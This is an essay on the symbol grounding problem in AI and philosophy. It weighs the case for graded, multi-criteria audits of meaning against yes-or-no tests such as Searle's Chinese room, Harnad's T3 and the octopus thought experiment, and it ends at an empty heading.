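# Grounding as a graded audit or a yes-or-no property: the case for multi-criteria profiles of meaning, and the objections

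## The symbol grounding problem and its yes-or-no tests

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol comes to be about something. The word "cat" consists of three letters whose shapes have nothing to do with cats, yet English speakers use it to talk about the animals and can point one out. A computer program can store the same word, look it up and place it in grammatical sentences, all by rules that depend only on the letters. Are the program's words about cats as well, or do they only seem so to the people who read them? Grounding is the name for the connection at issue, between a symbol or an internal state and what it is about. (Metaphysicians use the same word for the way one fact holds in virtue of another, and chatbot developers use it for tying answers to cited sources; neither sense bears on this problem.)

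Four terms recur in the debate: symbol, representation, referent and content. Suppose someone tells a household robot to pick up the red mug. The word "mug", as a string of characters or a sound, is the symbol. The state it produces inside the robot, such as a pattern of numbers in a neural network, is a representation. The referent is the actual mug on the counter. The content is what the instruction conveys: that there is a mug, that it is red, and that the robot should lift it. If someone has already put the mug away, the instruction has lost its referent but still has content, because it still makes sense.

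For decades, the usual way to decide whether a system's symbols have this connection was a binary test, with "grounded" and "not grounded" as the only possible results. *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2025), the source of the mug example, proposes replacing it with an audit that measures several things about a system and reports them as a profile. Knowing the older tests and the two thought experiments behind them makes this proposal easier to judge.

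### The room and the dictionary

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although that detail was not in the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued against the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

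Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing that he cannot read. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those of the first, and a third, with more rules for which characters to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and what he hands back answers. With practice his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything the computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

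The best-known reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper does the understanding. Searle answers that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics can insist that a second, Chinese-speaking mind has formed in his head without his noticing. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, accepts Searle's conclusion about programs and finds the second mind far-fetched, but concedes that the thought experiment does not strictly rule it out.

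In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) turned the puzzle into one about symbols. He defines a symbol system by eight conditions. Roughly, the system has tokens of arbitrary shape, explicit rules for combining them by shape alone, and a systematic interpretation that fits the whole. A person can read such a system as being about horses or hamburgers, but the meaning then comes from the reader, as it does with a book.

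Harnad's illustration is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who tries to learn the language from it looks up one string of unknown characters, finds only more of them, and never learns what any of them mean. This is very hard for a person learning Chinese as a second language, but possible. Cryptologists have deciphered dead scripts under similar conditions because they already have a language and a lifetime of experience with the things people write about. Harnad thinks it is impossible for a learner with no first language, and even the whole of Chinese literature would not help. An Alignment Forum post, *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, uses a variant to show how little may be missing. An encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script, is nearly useless, but a short text in both Linear A and English would make it readable.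 The short text contains almost none of the encyclopaedia's information, but it links Linear A to a language that is already connected to the world.

Harnad escapes the loop by grounding symbols in the senses, in three stages. First, a person who sees a horse forms an icon, an analog copy of the shape the horse casts on the retina. Icons are enough for judging whether two views are alike, but not for naming, because views of horses shade into views of mules and donkeys. Naming requires a second stage, a detector that keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from whatever they might be confused with. Most such detectors have to be learned by trial and correction, and Harnad suggested neural networks for the job. The name "horse" attaches to the detector's output, but Harnad counts it as a meaningful symbol only at the third stage, when it can be combined with other labels to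 form statements. For example, "zebra" can inherit its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", so a person who has never seen a zebra but knows it is a horse with stripes could recognize one at first sight.

On this account, only a small number of words need direct contact with the world. In a later post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) puts the smallest set from which all the other words in a dictionary can be defined at perhaps 1,000 content words.

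### Harnad's robot

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine which people cannot tell from a human correspondent deserves the same credit for thinking as the human. Harnad calls this text-only test T2, or the "pen-pal" test. His own standard for symbol grounding is T3, which requires a robot to match people in everything they do with objects as well as everything they write.

To pass, the robot must have the full range of human verbal and bodily capacities, and no one should be able to tell them apart from another person's, for a lifetime if need be. Fooling judges for an evening does not count. Harnad uses the word "toys" for systems that reproduce only part of human ability, such as playing chess, and places them below the scale. His reason is that there are many ways to build something that plays chess, most of them unlike the human way, and far fewer ways to build something that does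 everything a person does. Partial success is therefore weak evidence that the builder has found the right mechanism.

In 1990 Harnad wrote that a model able to pass the test "would be grounded in the world". He leaves open whether it would also have a mind, in the sense that being it feels like something, because no outside test can settle that for anything.

Searle would reject even the narrower verdict. In 1980 he answered the robot proposal by imagining his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Harnad replies that Searle can stand in for a program, because a program stays the same whatever runs it, but can't stand in the same way for cameras and motors, which are physical devices. Searle is therefore no longer doing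 everything the candidate does, so his failure to understand shows nothing about whether the whole system understands. The two disagree about whether sensors are part of what understands or only another source of characters. T3 can't settle this, because both views are compatible with a robot that passes it.

In 2001 Harnad hypothesized that only a system with a robot's capacities could pass T2, since long conversation about real things would draw on them. In 2025 he writes that large language models pass T2 without any such capacities by "cheating", which means exploiting an enormous store of text that grounded people wrote. So by his own account the hypothesis has failed. His view of grounding survives, since he had said in advance that an ungrounded program which passed T2 would show a fault in T2. But the failed hypothesis shows how much a binary test depends on guesses about what could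 pass it.

A yes-or-no test can also be too hard to be useful. *Peeking Behind the Screen* compares the standard Turing test (T2) to a test of strength that involves a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody passes, so the test can't distinguish stronger people from weaker ones. The article holds that only something with a human body and a human life could pass T2, which language models have made look doubtful. The comparison is more convincing for T3, which includes all of T2 and adds the rest of human behaviour.

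### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding, approach the problem through learning. They distinguish form, the observable marks and sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer almost anything A says. It then cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

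The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt turned out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A reads meaning into the reply herself. The octopus finally fails when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon.

To pass Bender and Koller's test, the octopus in their story would have to connect words with things. In the plainest version of this requirement, given early in the story, it must pick out a word's referent from a set of physical objects. In a companion case, a model learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that this demand is unfair given the model's training data, but say that is their point, because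 nothing in the text ties "dog" to anything in the pictures.

Searle grants that the program's answers could be perfect but still denies that it understands. Bender and Koller instead predict that the answers will eventually go wrong, because people keep finding new things to say about a changing world. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A much better reply from a newer model would not clearly refute them, however, because the octopus argument covers only systems trained on form alone. They exempt systems that also learn from images or from people's reactions, as many current chatbots do.

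Their own wording is also less binary than their thesis. They say that BERT, another language model of the period, has probably learned "something about meaning", and that a learner has "partial grounding" if it can interpret the input-output tests in a body of program code. If grounding can be partial, it is useful to know how much there is, and in what respect.

### Three choices in a graded audit

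One response is to split the question in two and still answer each part yes or no. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, the computer scientist Søgaard (2025) separates inferential semantics, which is how words and texts relate to one another, from referential semantics, which is how they relate to the world. Knowing that whoever buys a car buys a vehicle is inferential, while finding the car is referential. He places Searle and the octopus argument in a camp that says language models have neither kind, and describes other camps that say they have only the inferential kind. He argues that they have both. He compares the camps in a grid of plus signs and blanks.

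Quigley and Maynard divide grounding into further criteria and measure each one. Four of these criteria matter most here. Accuracy is whether the robot takes "the red mug" to mean what the speaker meant. Causal basis is whether the robot would do worse without the mechanism credited with its success, and whether training or design kept that mechanism because it helped. Robustness is whether the robot's interpretation stays the same when the light changes or the speaker mumbles. Composition is whether the robot builds the meaning of a phrase from its parts, so that once it has learned "red" and "bowl" in other phrases, it can understand "red bowl" the first time it hears it.

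The phrase "graded audit" covers three separate choices about how to judge grounding: whether to use one criterion or several, whether to record pass/fail or a degree on each criterion, and whether to keep multiple results separate or merge them into one. A single criterion leaves nothing to merge, so there are six possible combinations, and it is easy to find or imagine an example of each.

| Criteria | Result on each | Reported | Example |
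|---|---|---|---|
| One | Pass or fail | As it stands | T3: does the robot match people in everything they can do? |
| One | Degree | As it stands | Searle's understanding of languages: full for English, less for French, less again for German, none for Chinese |
| Several | Pass or fail | Side by side | Søgaard's grid of inferential and referential semantics |
| Several | Pass or fail | Merged | Harnad's two conditions of 1990, both required |
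| Several | Degree | Side by side | Quigley and Maynard's profile |
| Several | Degree | Merged | A weighted average of the measurements in such a profile |

Searle's Chinese room is the standard argument for a sharp line, but Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees and maintains only that the computer has none. Harnad's 1990 paper also uses more than one criterion. It sets a formal condition, that the candidate meet all eight clauses of the definition of a symbol system, and a behavioural one, that it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A neural network that names animals correctly but cannot combine the names fails the formal condition, while a program that combines symbols faultlessly but cannot identify a horse fails the behavioural one. Harnad's single verdict, "ungrounded" or not yet meaningful, would not show which condition had failed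 if he did not also tell the reader.

Because the choices are independent, an argument for one does not establish the others. Evidence that a robot can be both accurate and fragile supports using at least two criteria, but has no bearing on whether each should have a pass mark. Someone who thinks that reference comes in degrees may still hold that it is the only thing worth measuring. Graded measurements can also support verdicts. Quigley and Maynard's audit can produce passes and fails, provided the auditor has declared the acceptable values beforehand. Where there is no such value, the measurement is only a description.

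## Arguments for several criteria and for degrees

Four arguments support replacing a single yes-or-no verdict on grounding with a more detailed assessment. Stating each as numbered premises makes it easier to see whether it supports several criteria, degrees or both, and where it can fail.

### Lost diagnosis

1. Systems misinterpret symbols in different ways.
2. Different faults call for different repairs.
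3. The verdict "not grounded" is the same for all of these faults.
4. Therefore, anyone who wants to repair a system needs results on several criteria.

A binary test of grounding gives the same result to three household robots that bring the wrong thing when someone asks for the red mug, even if they fail for different reasons. The first has learned the wrong colour for "red". The second knows both words but can't combine them, so it brings any mug, or anything red. The third does well in daylight but fails under the kitchen lamp. Better examples of red might correct the first robot's mistake, but they would do nothing for the second.

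Quigley and Maynard (2026) list five patterns of this kind in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, the current version of their proposal. Each pattern leads to a different question.

| Result of the audit | What to find out next |
|---|---|
| The system combines words exactly by the rule but misinterprets single words | Whether correcting the single words improves accuracy and leaves the combining intact |
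| It interprets phrases accurately but departs from the declared rule for combining words | Whether the rule suits the language and, if so, how the system manages without it |
| It interprets familiar phrases accurately but not new ones | Whether it misinterprets the words, departs from the rule, or both |
| It is accurate until something disturbs it | Where the disturbance enters and which mechanism amplifies it |
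| It is accurate only when the auditor supplies a tool for reading its internal states | Whether the system itself does anything equivalent |

One of their audits shows how this helps. A simulated agent follows commands that consist of a colour and a direction. It interprets "red" and "west" accurately, but goes to the wrong place on "red west", a command that was not in its training. Adding its own interpretations of the two words would have brought it close enough to succeed, so the fault is in how it combines them. This narrows down the possible repairs but doesn't identify the right one. The agent may have memorized whole phrases, but that is only one hypothesis, and Quigley and Maynard insist that only a new evaluation can show whether a repair works. Premise 2 is therefore safer if it claims only that different results call for different next tests.

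The main objection is that a checklist of passes and fails would do just as well as degrees. The useful finding about the simulated agent consists of three such results: the single words pass, the combined command fails, and the sum of the agent's own interpretations passes. These results are enough to locate the fault without the exact distances. The objection succeeds, so the argument supports several criteria but not degrees.

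Degrees become useful once someone starts repairing a system, because they show partial progress. If an error must be below 0.5 to pass and retraining reduces it from 0.9 to 0.6, the checklist records a fail both times, so the retraining looks useless even though it removed a third of the error. However, this is an objection to pass marks, and it needs a separate argument.

The argument also depends on real systems meeting some criteria while failing others. If every accurate system were also robust, one test would be enough for both.

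### Lost information

1. Errors, the effects of disturbances and success rates all lie on scales.
2. Replacing a position on a scale with "pass" or "fail" discards the differences within each group.
3. Those differences carry useful information.
4. Therefore, an audit should record degrees.

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from psychology, where researchers often measure something on a scale and then divide people into "high" and "low" groups. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) found this practice in 110 of 958 articles from three leading journals, and only 22 of those gave a reason for it.

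Imagine four people on an anxiety scale. A scores far below the average, B just below it, C just above it and D far above it. If we split the scale at the average, A and B count as the same, and so do C and D. But B and C count as different, even though they are closer to each other than either is to A or D.

The cost has an exact formula. Suppose that a score X has a correlation of r with an outcome Y, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution. If researchers cut X into two groups, the correlation becomes

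r × h / √(pq)

where p and q are the proportions of people on either side of the cut, and h is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For a cut at the average, p and q are both 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the correlation shrinks to 0.798 of its former size. The share of the variation in Y that X accounts for is the square of the correlation, so it shrinks to 0.637 of what it was. Cuts further out cost more. One standard deviation from the average, only 0.662 of the correlation remains.

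These losses make a study less likely to detect a real relationship. With 50 people and a true correlation of 0.40, researchers have an 84% chance of detecting it. If they split X at the average, the chance falls to 63%, the same as if they had kept the original scores of only 32 people. If they split Y as well, it falls to 45%.

Cutting scores into two groups can also make a criterion appear to have an effect it doesn't have. MacCallum and colleagues constructed data on 100 imaginary people with two scores that had a correlation of 0.50. Only one of the scores had an effect of its own on the outcome, but when they split both at the median, the other also appeared to have a statistically significant effect. This happens because people in the "high" group on the relevant score still differ on that score, and those who are also high on the irrelevant one tend to have more of it. Similarly,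 if accurate systems tend to be robust, and only accuracy helps in use, a table of passes and fails could make robustness look helpful in its own right.

Psychiatry allows a comparison on real data, because researchers can record depression either as a diagnosis or as a severity score. Markon and colleagues, in *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology* (2011), pooled 58 studies with 59,575 participants. Continuous measures were 15% more reliable (more consistent) and 37% more valid (better at tracking what they are supposed to measure). The gain in validity would almost halve the number of participants a typical study needs. It appeared in every type of sample and every form of mental illness, though the conclusion comes "with important caveats". A gain of this size is plausible, because by the formula above, undoing a cut at the average would raise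 a correlation by 25%, and undoing a cut one standard deviation away would raise it by 51%.

One reason to doubt that this carries over to grounding is that there may really be two kinds of system, in which case a cut in the right place would mark a real difference. MacCallum and colleagues accept such cuts, but only if researchers first show with suitable statistical methods that the two types exist. They also mention cigarettes per day, where a large group of people score exactly zero and everyone else varies. Searle describes his own languages in a similar way, since he understands no Chinese and understands the other languages to varying degrees. Even in cases like these, a cut discards information, as when it puts light and heavy smokers in the same group.

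A cut can also do harm when it separates real groups. *Checking assumptions*, an article on sex and gender in health research, simulated the effect of replacing a continuous measure with the labels "male" and "female". The replacement reduced statistical power by 30 to 80% when the group averages were no more than 1.2 standard deviations apart. The loss disappeared only when the groups were further apart and the measure was also very strongly related to the outcome. Nobody yet knows whether grounded and ungrounded systems form groups that distinct. Quigley and Maynard audit only two systems, the simulated agent and a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), which is far too few to reveal clusters.

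An auditor with rough measurements does better to report them with their uncertainty than to convert them to pass or fail, because splitting scores into high and low makes them less reliable. A measure with a reliability of 0.80 drops to between 0.50 and 0.60 after a split in the middle, depending on how the true score is defined. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* likewise finds that split data require substantially larger samples, especially when reliability is low. These findings count against the defence of pass marks that rough measurements can be trusted only to separate high from low.

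A more serious difficulty is that these calculations assume a scale on which distances are meaningful. Metres provide one for how far a robot ended up from where it should have gone. It is less clear that a scale exists for how badly a system has misunderstood a promise, and Quigley and Maynard admit that how to measure social meaning is unsettled. Where no one can defend a scale, an auditor may be able to justify only a pass or fail.

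Even with a good scale, the argument only supports recording graded measurements of a system. Grounding itself could still be a yes-or-no property, just as pregnancy is, even though a pregnancy test responds to a hormone level that varies continuously. The reason to record the measurements is that a reader can use them to reach a verdict later, but can't work them out from the verdict alone.

### Disagreement between theories

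1. Theories of meaning disagree about what connects a symbol with what it is about.
2. A system can meet the condition in one theory without meeting the condition in another.
3. Anyone who designs a binary test has to decide which conditions count.
4. People who disagree about that can still agree on a separate result for each condition.
5. Therefore, separate results are a better common basis for research than a verdict.

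In *Understanding AI*, the philosopher Holger Lyre (2024) divides theories of meaning into three groups and derives a kind of grounding from each. On his account, a system can have more or less of each kind.

Functional grounding comes from theories that define a symbol's meaning as its role within a system. A chess bishop, for example, refers to nothing outside the game and is defined by moving and capturing along diagonals. MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and its rules by playing against itself, and Lyre concludes that its pieces have functional grounding. He contrasts MuZero with Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 largely through brute-force search and heuristics built in by its designers. So it matters to Lyre that the program learned a model of the game, and good play alone is not enough. Words also have roles, including the inferential relations that Søgaard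 describes. Language models extract a vast network of these relations from text, and Lyre rates their functional grounding as "decent".

The concept of social grounding comes from theories on which meaning is use, an idea associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, a speaker's words mean something because the speaker takes part in a community's shared practices. By this measure MuZero does not really play chess, because it has no part in the human activity of playing games. Children acquire social grounding as they grow into a language community, and Lyre thinks language models acquire it as people find them useful and treat them as partners in communication. Training on human ratings of their answers gives them some initial social grounding. He calls the models' social grounding "weak" and compares the strongest models of the time with young children.

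Causal grounding comes from theories on which a word refers to a thing because a chain of causes connects them. A model trained only on text has had no contact with cats, but the people who wrote the text have, so Lyre calls the model's causal grounding "indirect". His main evidence is that language models develop world models, which are internal representations whose structure resembles the world's. For example, he cites Abdou and colleagues, who recovered the structure of human colour perception from text-only models.

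Lyre argues that causal grounding itself comes in degrees, and illustrates this with Papageno, a man who grows up in a bare room with unlimited books, newspapers, radio and telephone calls, but no pictures. He is in the same position as a language model. Pictures and video would ground him further, although they could all be fake. Direct perception would be better still, but if he could not move, he would be like a patient with complete locked-in syndrome. Only a Papageno who can see, move and act has full causal grounding.

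This ranks four cases but gives no distances between them, so it would not support the kind of calculation MacCallum and colleagues make. Lyre's three verdicts are not on a common scale either, because "decent" and "weak" describe the amount of grounding, while "indirect" describes how it comes about. He also uses the structures that models learn from text as evidence for both functional and causal grounding, so those two verdicts are not independent.

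Lyre predicted that systems would move from indirect to direct causal grounding "very soon". Models that accept images and sound have since become ordinary, but by his standard this is a smaller step than it seems, because it only gives Papageno pictures and recordings. Language models that control robots go further, since they have cameras and motors. His verdict that social grounding is "weak" is more outdated. It is now too low by his own criterion, which is how far people include models in their everyday use of language. People include them much more now than in early 2024. Models also act as agents that write files and run software, rather than only conversing.

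In a more recent talk, *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, Defays (2026) builds on Lyre's distinctions but is less willing to grant language models a causal connection to the world. He credits them with strong inferential understanding and a weak form of referential understanding. As evidence of referential understanding, he cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They found representations of the board inside the model that affected its predictions. Defays argues that current systems lack experiential understanding, the kind that comes from having nearly slipped on ice, because they have no bodies or sensations. This is true of a chatbot but less obviously true of a robot with touch sensors.

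The objection to the whole argument is that choosing what to measure already favors some views of meaning over others. Lyre sets conscious experience aside at the start, so anyone who thinks understanding requires it will reject his list. Defays adds experience of the world as a separate kind. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding and hold that the problem is about only one of them. A causal theorist can accept every result on Lyre's list and dismiss the functional ones as irrelevant.

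Quigley and Maynard partly avoid this by letting the auditor choose the standard, which can come from success in dealing with objects, the inferences people draw, or the norms of a community. A causal theorist and a follower of Wittgenstein can then each commission an audit of the same system, but each still has to persuade the other that their own audit is the one that counts. Quigley and Maynard accept this. They write that declaring a standard exposes the disagreement to inspection, but only argument about the standards can resolve it.

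Premise 4 is therefore true but limited, since people can agree on the results without agreeing on which of them matter for meaning. Agreement on the results is still useful because it separates out the part of the dispute that experiments can settle. For example, whether a model represents the Othello board is a question of fact, and Searle and Lyre could accept the same answer.

Defays raises a different doubt, about whether the criteria are separate. If inference, reference and a grasp of other people's intentions all emerge from learning to predict text, they may be different levels of one ability rather than distinct kinds of understanding. A profile would then contain several measurements of the same thing. Their common origin does not prove this, since abilities that come from the same training can still fail separately, but using several criteria requires evidence that these abilities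 do.

### Gradual acquisition

1. A newborn grasps no words, and an adult grasps many of them fully.
2. There is no visible moment in between at which grasp begins.
3. If grounding were all-or-nothing, there would be such a moment.
4. Therefore, grounding comes in degrees.

Lyre relies on this argument when he writes that people are born without any semantic grounding, gain it as they grow up, and can lose it through dementia. He treats the pattern as familiar and gives no data for it.

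The usual reply is that a blurred boundary still has clear cases on both sides. There is no exact moment when day turns into night, yet noon is day and midnight is night. Similarly, a newborn could clearly lack grounding and an adult clearly have it, with some years in between when the question has no definite answer. This is different from saying that the adult has more grounding than the newborn. Quigley and Maynard mention that a vague word can be represented either by the whole set of acceptable sharp boundaries or by a degree of membership that rises from none to full. Gradual acquisition is compatible with either representation.

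Premise 2 also does not distinguish a vocabulary from a single word. If a child learned a thousand words, each in an instant but on different days, the child's overall grasp of language would rise smoothly even though the grasp of each word was all-or-nothing. Conversely, a child's idea of "dog" might improve a little every week while a pass-or-fail test showed nothing for months and then a sudden success. So neither a smooth average nor a jump in test results reveals how grounding itself develops.

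To find out, researchers would have to track individual words with a graded measure. This is easier with AI systems than with children, because developers can save copies of a model throughout training and run the same audit on each one. Quigley and Maynard leave such studies to later work, but warn that repeated audits have to separate changes in the system from changes in the standard and the test items. Until someone does these studies, gradual acquisition is the weakest of the four arguments.

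### Grounded to a given referent

Some cases may look like partial grounding only because the question is incomplete. Stuart Armstrong, the AI safety researcher who gave the Linear A example, suggests asking whether a symbol is grounded to a given referent, instead of whether it is grounded at all.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might have learned how the word "snow" goes with the word "cold" in people's writing, but not how actual snow goes with low temperatures. Its symbol "snow" would then be grounded to writing about the weather but not to the weather itself. That answer is better than "partly", which people may be tempted to give if they ask whether the symbol is grounded without specifying a referent. Two people who disagree about whether GPT-3's symbols are grounded may just have different referents in mind.

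Grounding is therefore relative to a referent. Armstrong's test for grounding in a particular referent also involves degrees, because the symbol has to be reliable enough, in a wide enough variety of environments, to serve as evidence about that referent. A digital thermometer and a meteorologist will usually agree on the temperature of a room. If someone puts the thermometer in the sun or in a fridge, its reading will be wrong, but the meteorologist will notice and correct for the problem. Armstrong counts the meteorologist's idea of temperature as grounded and the thermometer's reading as ungrounded. Many cases fall between these two, and someone has to decide how much reliability is enough.

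Armstrong adds that the same meteorologist, when off duty, might carelessly guess a temperature several degrees out and still know what temperature is. He therefore extends his test to her understanding of how temperature behaves, such as what sunlight does to a thermometer. An auditor who scored only the accuracy of her answers that day would underrate her understanding.

In Quigley and Maynard's audit, a system may similarly pass for reference to objects and fail for inference or social use. This adds to the case for reporting several results, but each could still be a yes or no.

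### What the arguments establish

A single verdict doesn't show which fault a robot has, and theorists disagree about which conditions matter. Both are good reasons for using several criteria. They are also reasons to keep the results separate, because an average would hide the robot's particular fault, or the condition a theorist cares about, just as thoroughly. Neither argument requires degrees, since each criterion could still be judged yes or no.

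The argument from lost information supports recording degrees wherever the auditor can defend the scale. It leaves open whether the auditor is measuring grounding itself or only evidence for it, as a test can measure the level of a hormone that indicates pregnancy even though pregnancy has no degrees. Of the four arguments, only the one from gradual acquisition is meant to show that grounding itself comes in degrees, and it shows only that any boundary would be hard to find.

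## The view that meaning has an all-or-nothing core

In 1980, Searle argued that a computer running a story program has "zero" understanding, like his car and his adding machine, whereas he understands German, though badly. He expected critics to point out that understanding comes in degrees, and he agreed that it does. He also accepted that people sometimes have to decide whether a case counts as understanding. But his argument relies only on clear cases, and he considered the computer one of them.

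In the same way, swimmers range from poor to excellent, but a brick can't swim at all. So intermediate cases, such as young children, don't answer Searle. His opponents have to show that the computer differs from him only in how much it understands. Searle also has to justify saying that the computer understands nothing, and he relies on the Chinese room thought experiment to do so. Anyone who rejects that thought experiment can accept everything he says about degrees of understanding and still disagree with him about computers.

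Other philosophers have tried to say more exactly what a system at zero would lack. One well-developed answer is reference.

### Reference as the basic kind of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five connections that researchers call grounding.

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
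| Sensorimotor | A concept and representations of sensing or moving | "Football" and the movement of a kick |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they are saying | Asking someone to repeat a garbled sentence |
| Epistemic | An expression and stored information | A medical program looking up its rules about infections |

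They treat referential grounding as basic because the other kinds don't solve the problem of Harnad's dictionary. Relating "bachelor" to "unmarried" only connects one word to another, and stored rules about infections are representations too. Two speakers can compare how they use the word "dog", but this helps them talk about dogs only if they already have some connection to dogs.

Sensorimotor grounding is harder to dismiss because it is Harnad's own solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and feels over a lifetime, along with every movement. A model learns to predict the next moment of these recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word. It would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it would have processed only recordings. Connecting the word to sensations would not explain how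 those sensations relate to an actual ball.

Harnad could answer that his learner sorts real things and finds out from the consequences when it is wrong, which the imaginary model never does. The thought experiment therefore counts against the idea that sensory data alone is enough for grounding, but not against learning by trial and error, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also regard as a source of grounding.

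### Two conditions for reference

Their own account draws on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on what it is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Similarly, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
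- **Selection:** evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet both conditions. People's dealings with uranium shape what they write about it, so a model that learns from their writing is indirectly connected to uranium. Most people's connection to enriched uranium is just as indirect. Developers then tune chatbots on human ratings that reward true answers, which favours internal states that help produce such answers.

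Information clearly comes in degrees. Suppose that an edge is present in half of all images, and that a detector is right in a proportion p of cases, whether or not there is an edge. The information it carries, in bits, is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A detector that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information, one that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03, and one that is right half the time carries none. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that information comes in degrees. They place text-only models, models trained on images and text, and the imaginary model on a continuum according to how much information about the world each can extract from its data.

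Selection can come in degrees, although it looks more like a yes-or-no matter because training either kept a state for a given reason or did not. Training adjusts a model in many small steps and for several reasons at once. Raters, for example, reward answers for being helpful and harmless as well as true. Training might keep one state mostly because it carries information about dates, and another mostly for other reasons. If any contribution from that information is enough for reference, reference is very easy to achieve. If the contribution has to be large enough, someone has to set a threshold, which looks no sharper than any other pass mark.

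So both conditions have graded components. A better argument for an all-or-nothing core starts from what the conditions are supposed to explain, which is how a state can be wrong.

### Being wrong and being about nothing

A clock that runs ten minutes slow is wrong about the time, but a stone can't be, because it isn't about the time at all. A clockmaker can make the clock more accurate by degrees, but it has to be about the time before it can be wrong. If symbols work the same way, accuracy can't be what makes them meaningful, because an auditor who measures a symbol's accuracy has already assumed that it is about something.

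The best argument for a core is that a state can be about something even when it is often wrong, and Coelho Mollo and Millière give examples. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. Their alarm state may be wrong most of the time, but it is still about predators. Likewise, a language model that sometimes invents facts can have states that refer.

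Good performance also doesn't guarantee reference. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to break instructions into steps, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that the body adds nothing to the model's grounding. In RT-2, a later system, training on robot actions does change the model, so the body can contribute to its grounding. Two such robots could fetch mugs equally well and still differ in what their bodies contribute to grounding.

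In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might have "alien" content, tracking features of the world that are useful for prediction but match no human concept. An auditor who compared such states with human meanings would record low accuracy, even though the states successfully referred to something else.

This view implies that two identical models can differ in whether they refer. Suppose a model is already so good that tuning on human ratings changes none of its parameters. If only tuning can supply reference, the tuned model refers and an untuned copy doesn't, although they are the same in every internal detail. Søgaard finds this absurd, especially since developers copy models all the time. A defender can reply that some properties depend on history, since even a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. Coelho Mollo and Millière also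 reduce the problem by allowing that prediction alone may supply reference in limited domains, such as the board game Othello.

Quigley and Maynard can't easily raise this objection, because their own framework has a similar consequence. Their "strong" grounding claim requires a system to have acquired its mechanisms through its own learning or evolution. They class weights copied from another model as imported, which rules out the strong claim. A model could therefore qualify while an exact copy of it did not, if the auditor counted the copy's history from the moment of copying.

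The two conditions may also be too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, asks about the automatic controllers that engineers tune to keep a machine on target. An oven controller has states that carry information about temperature, and the engineer keeps the settings that make it work, so it seems to refer to temperature as fully as any language model refers to uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they say that neurons can represent edges without understanding anything. But then a "yes" could be the least informative part of an assessment, even if the core is real. Most of what separates the oven from a household robot would be how many things each can represent, how accurately, and in what conditions.

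In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) rejects the idea that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. He proposes a "referential profile", a pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and corrections rather than a list of audit results. A person who refers to Paris can tell the French city from Paris, Texas, explain how it relates to other places and accept correction about it. Rhee's reason is that nobody can inspect another person's private connection to Paris, so people have to judge reference by patterns of use.

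That is a good account of how people find out whether someone refers to Paris. But it shows that reference consists of the pattern only if there is nothing more to reference than what others can observe, which supporters of an all-or-nothing core deny.

### Graded evidence for an ungraded property

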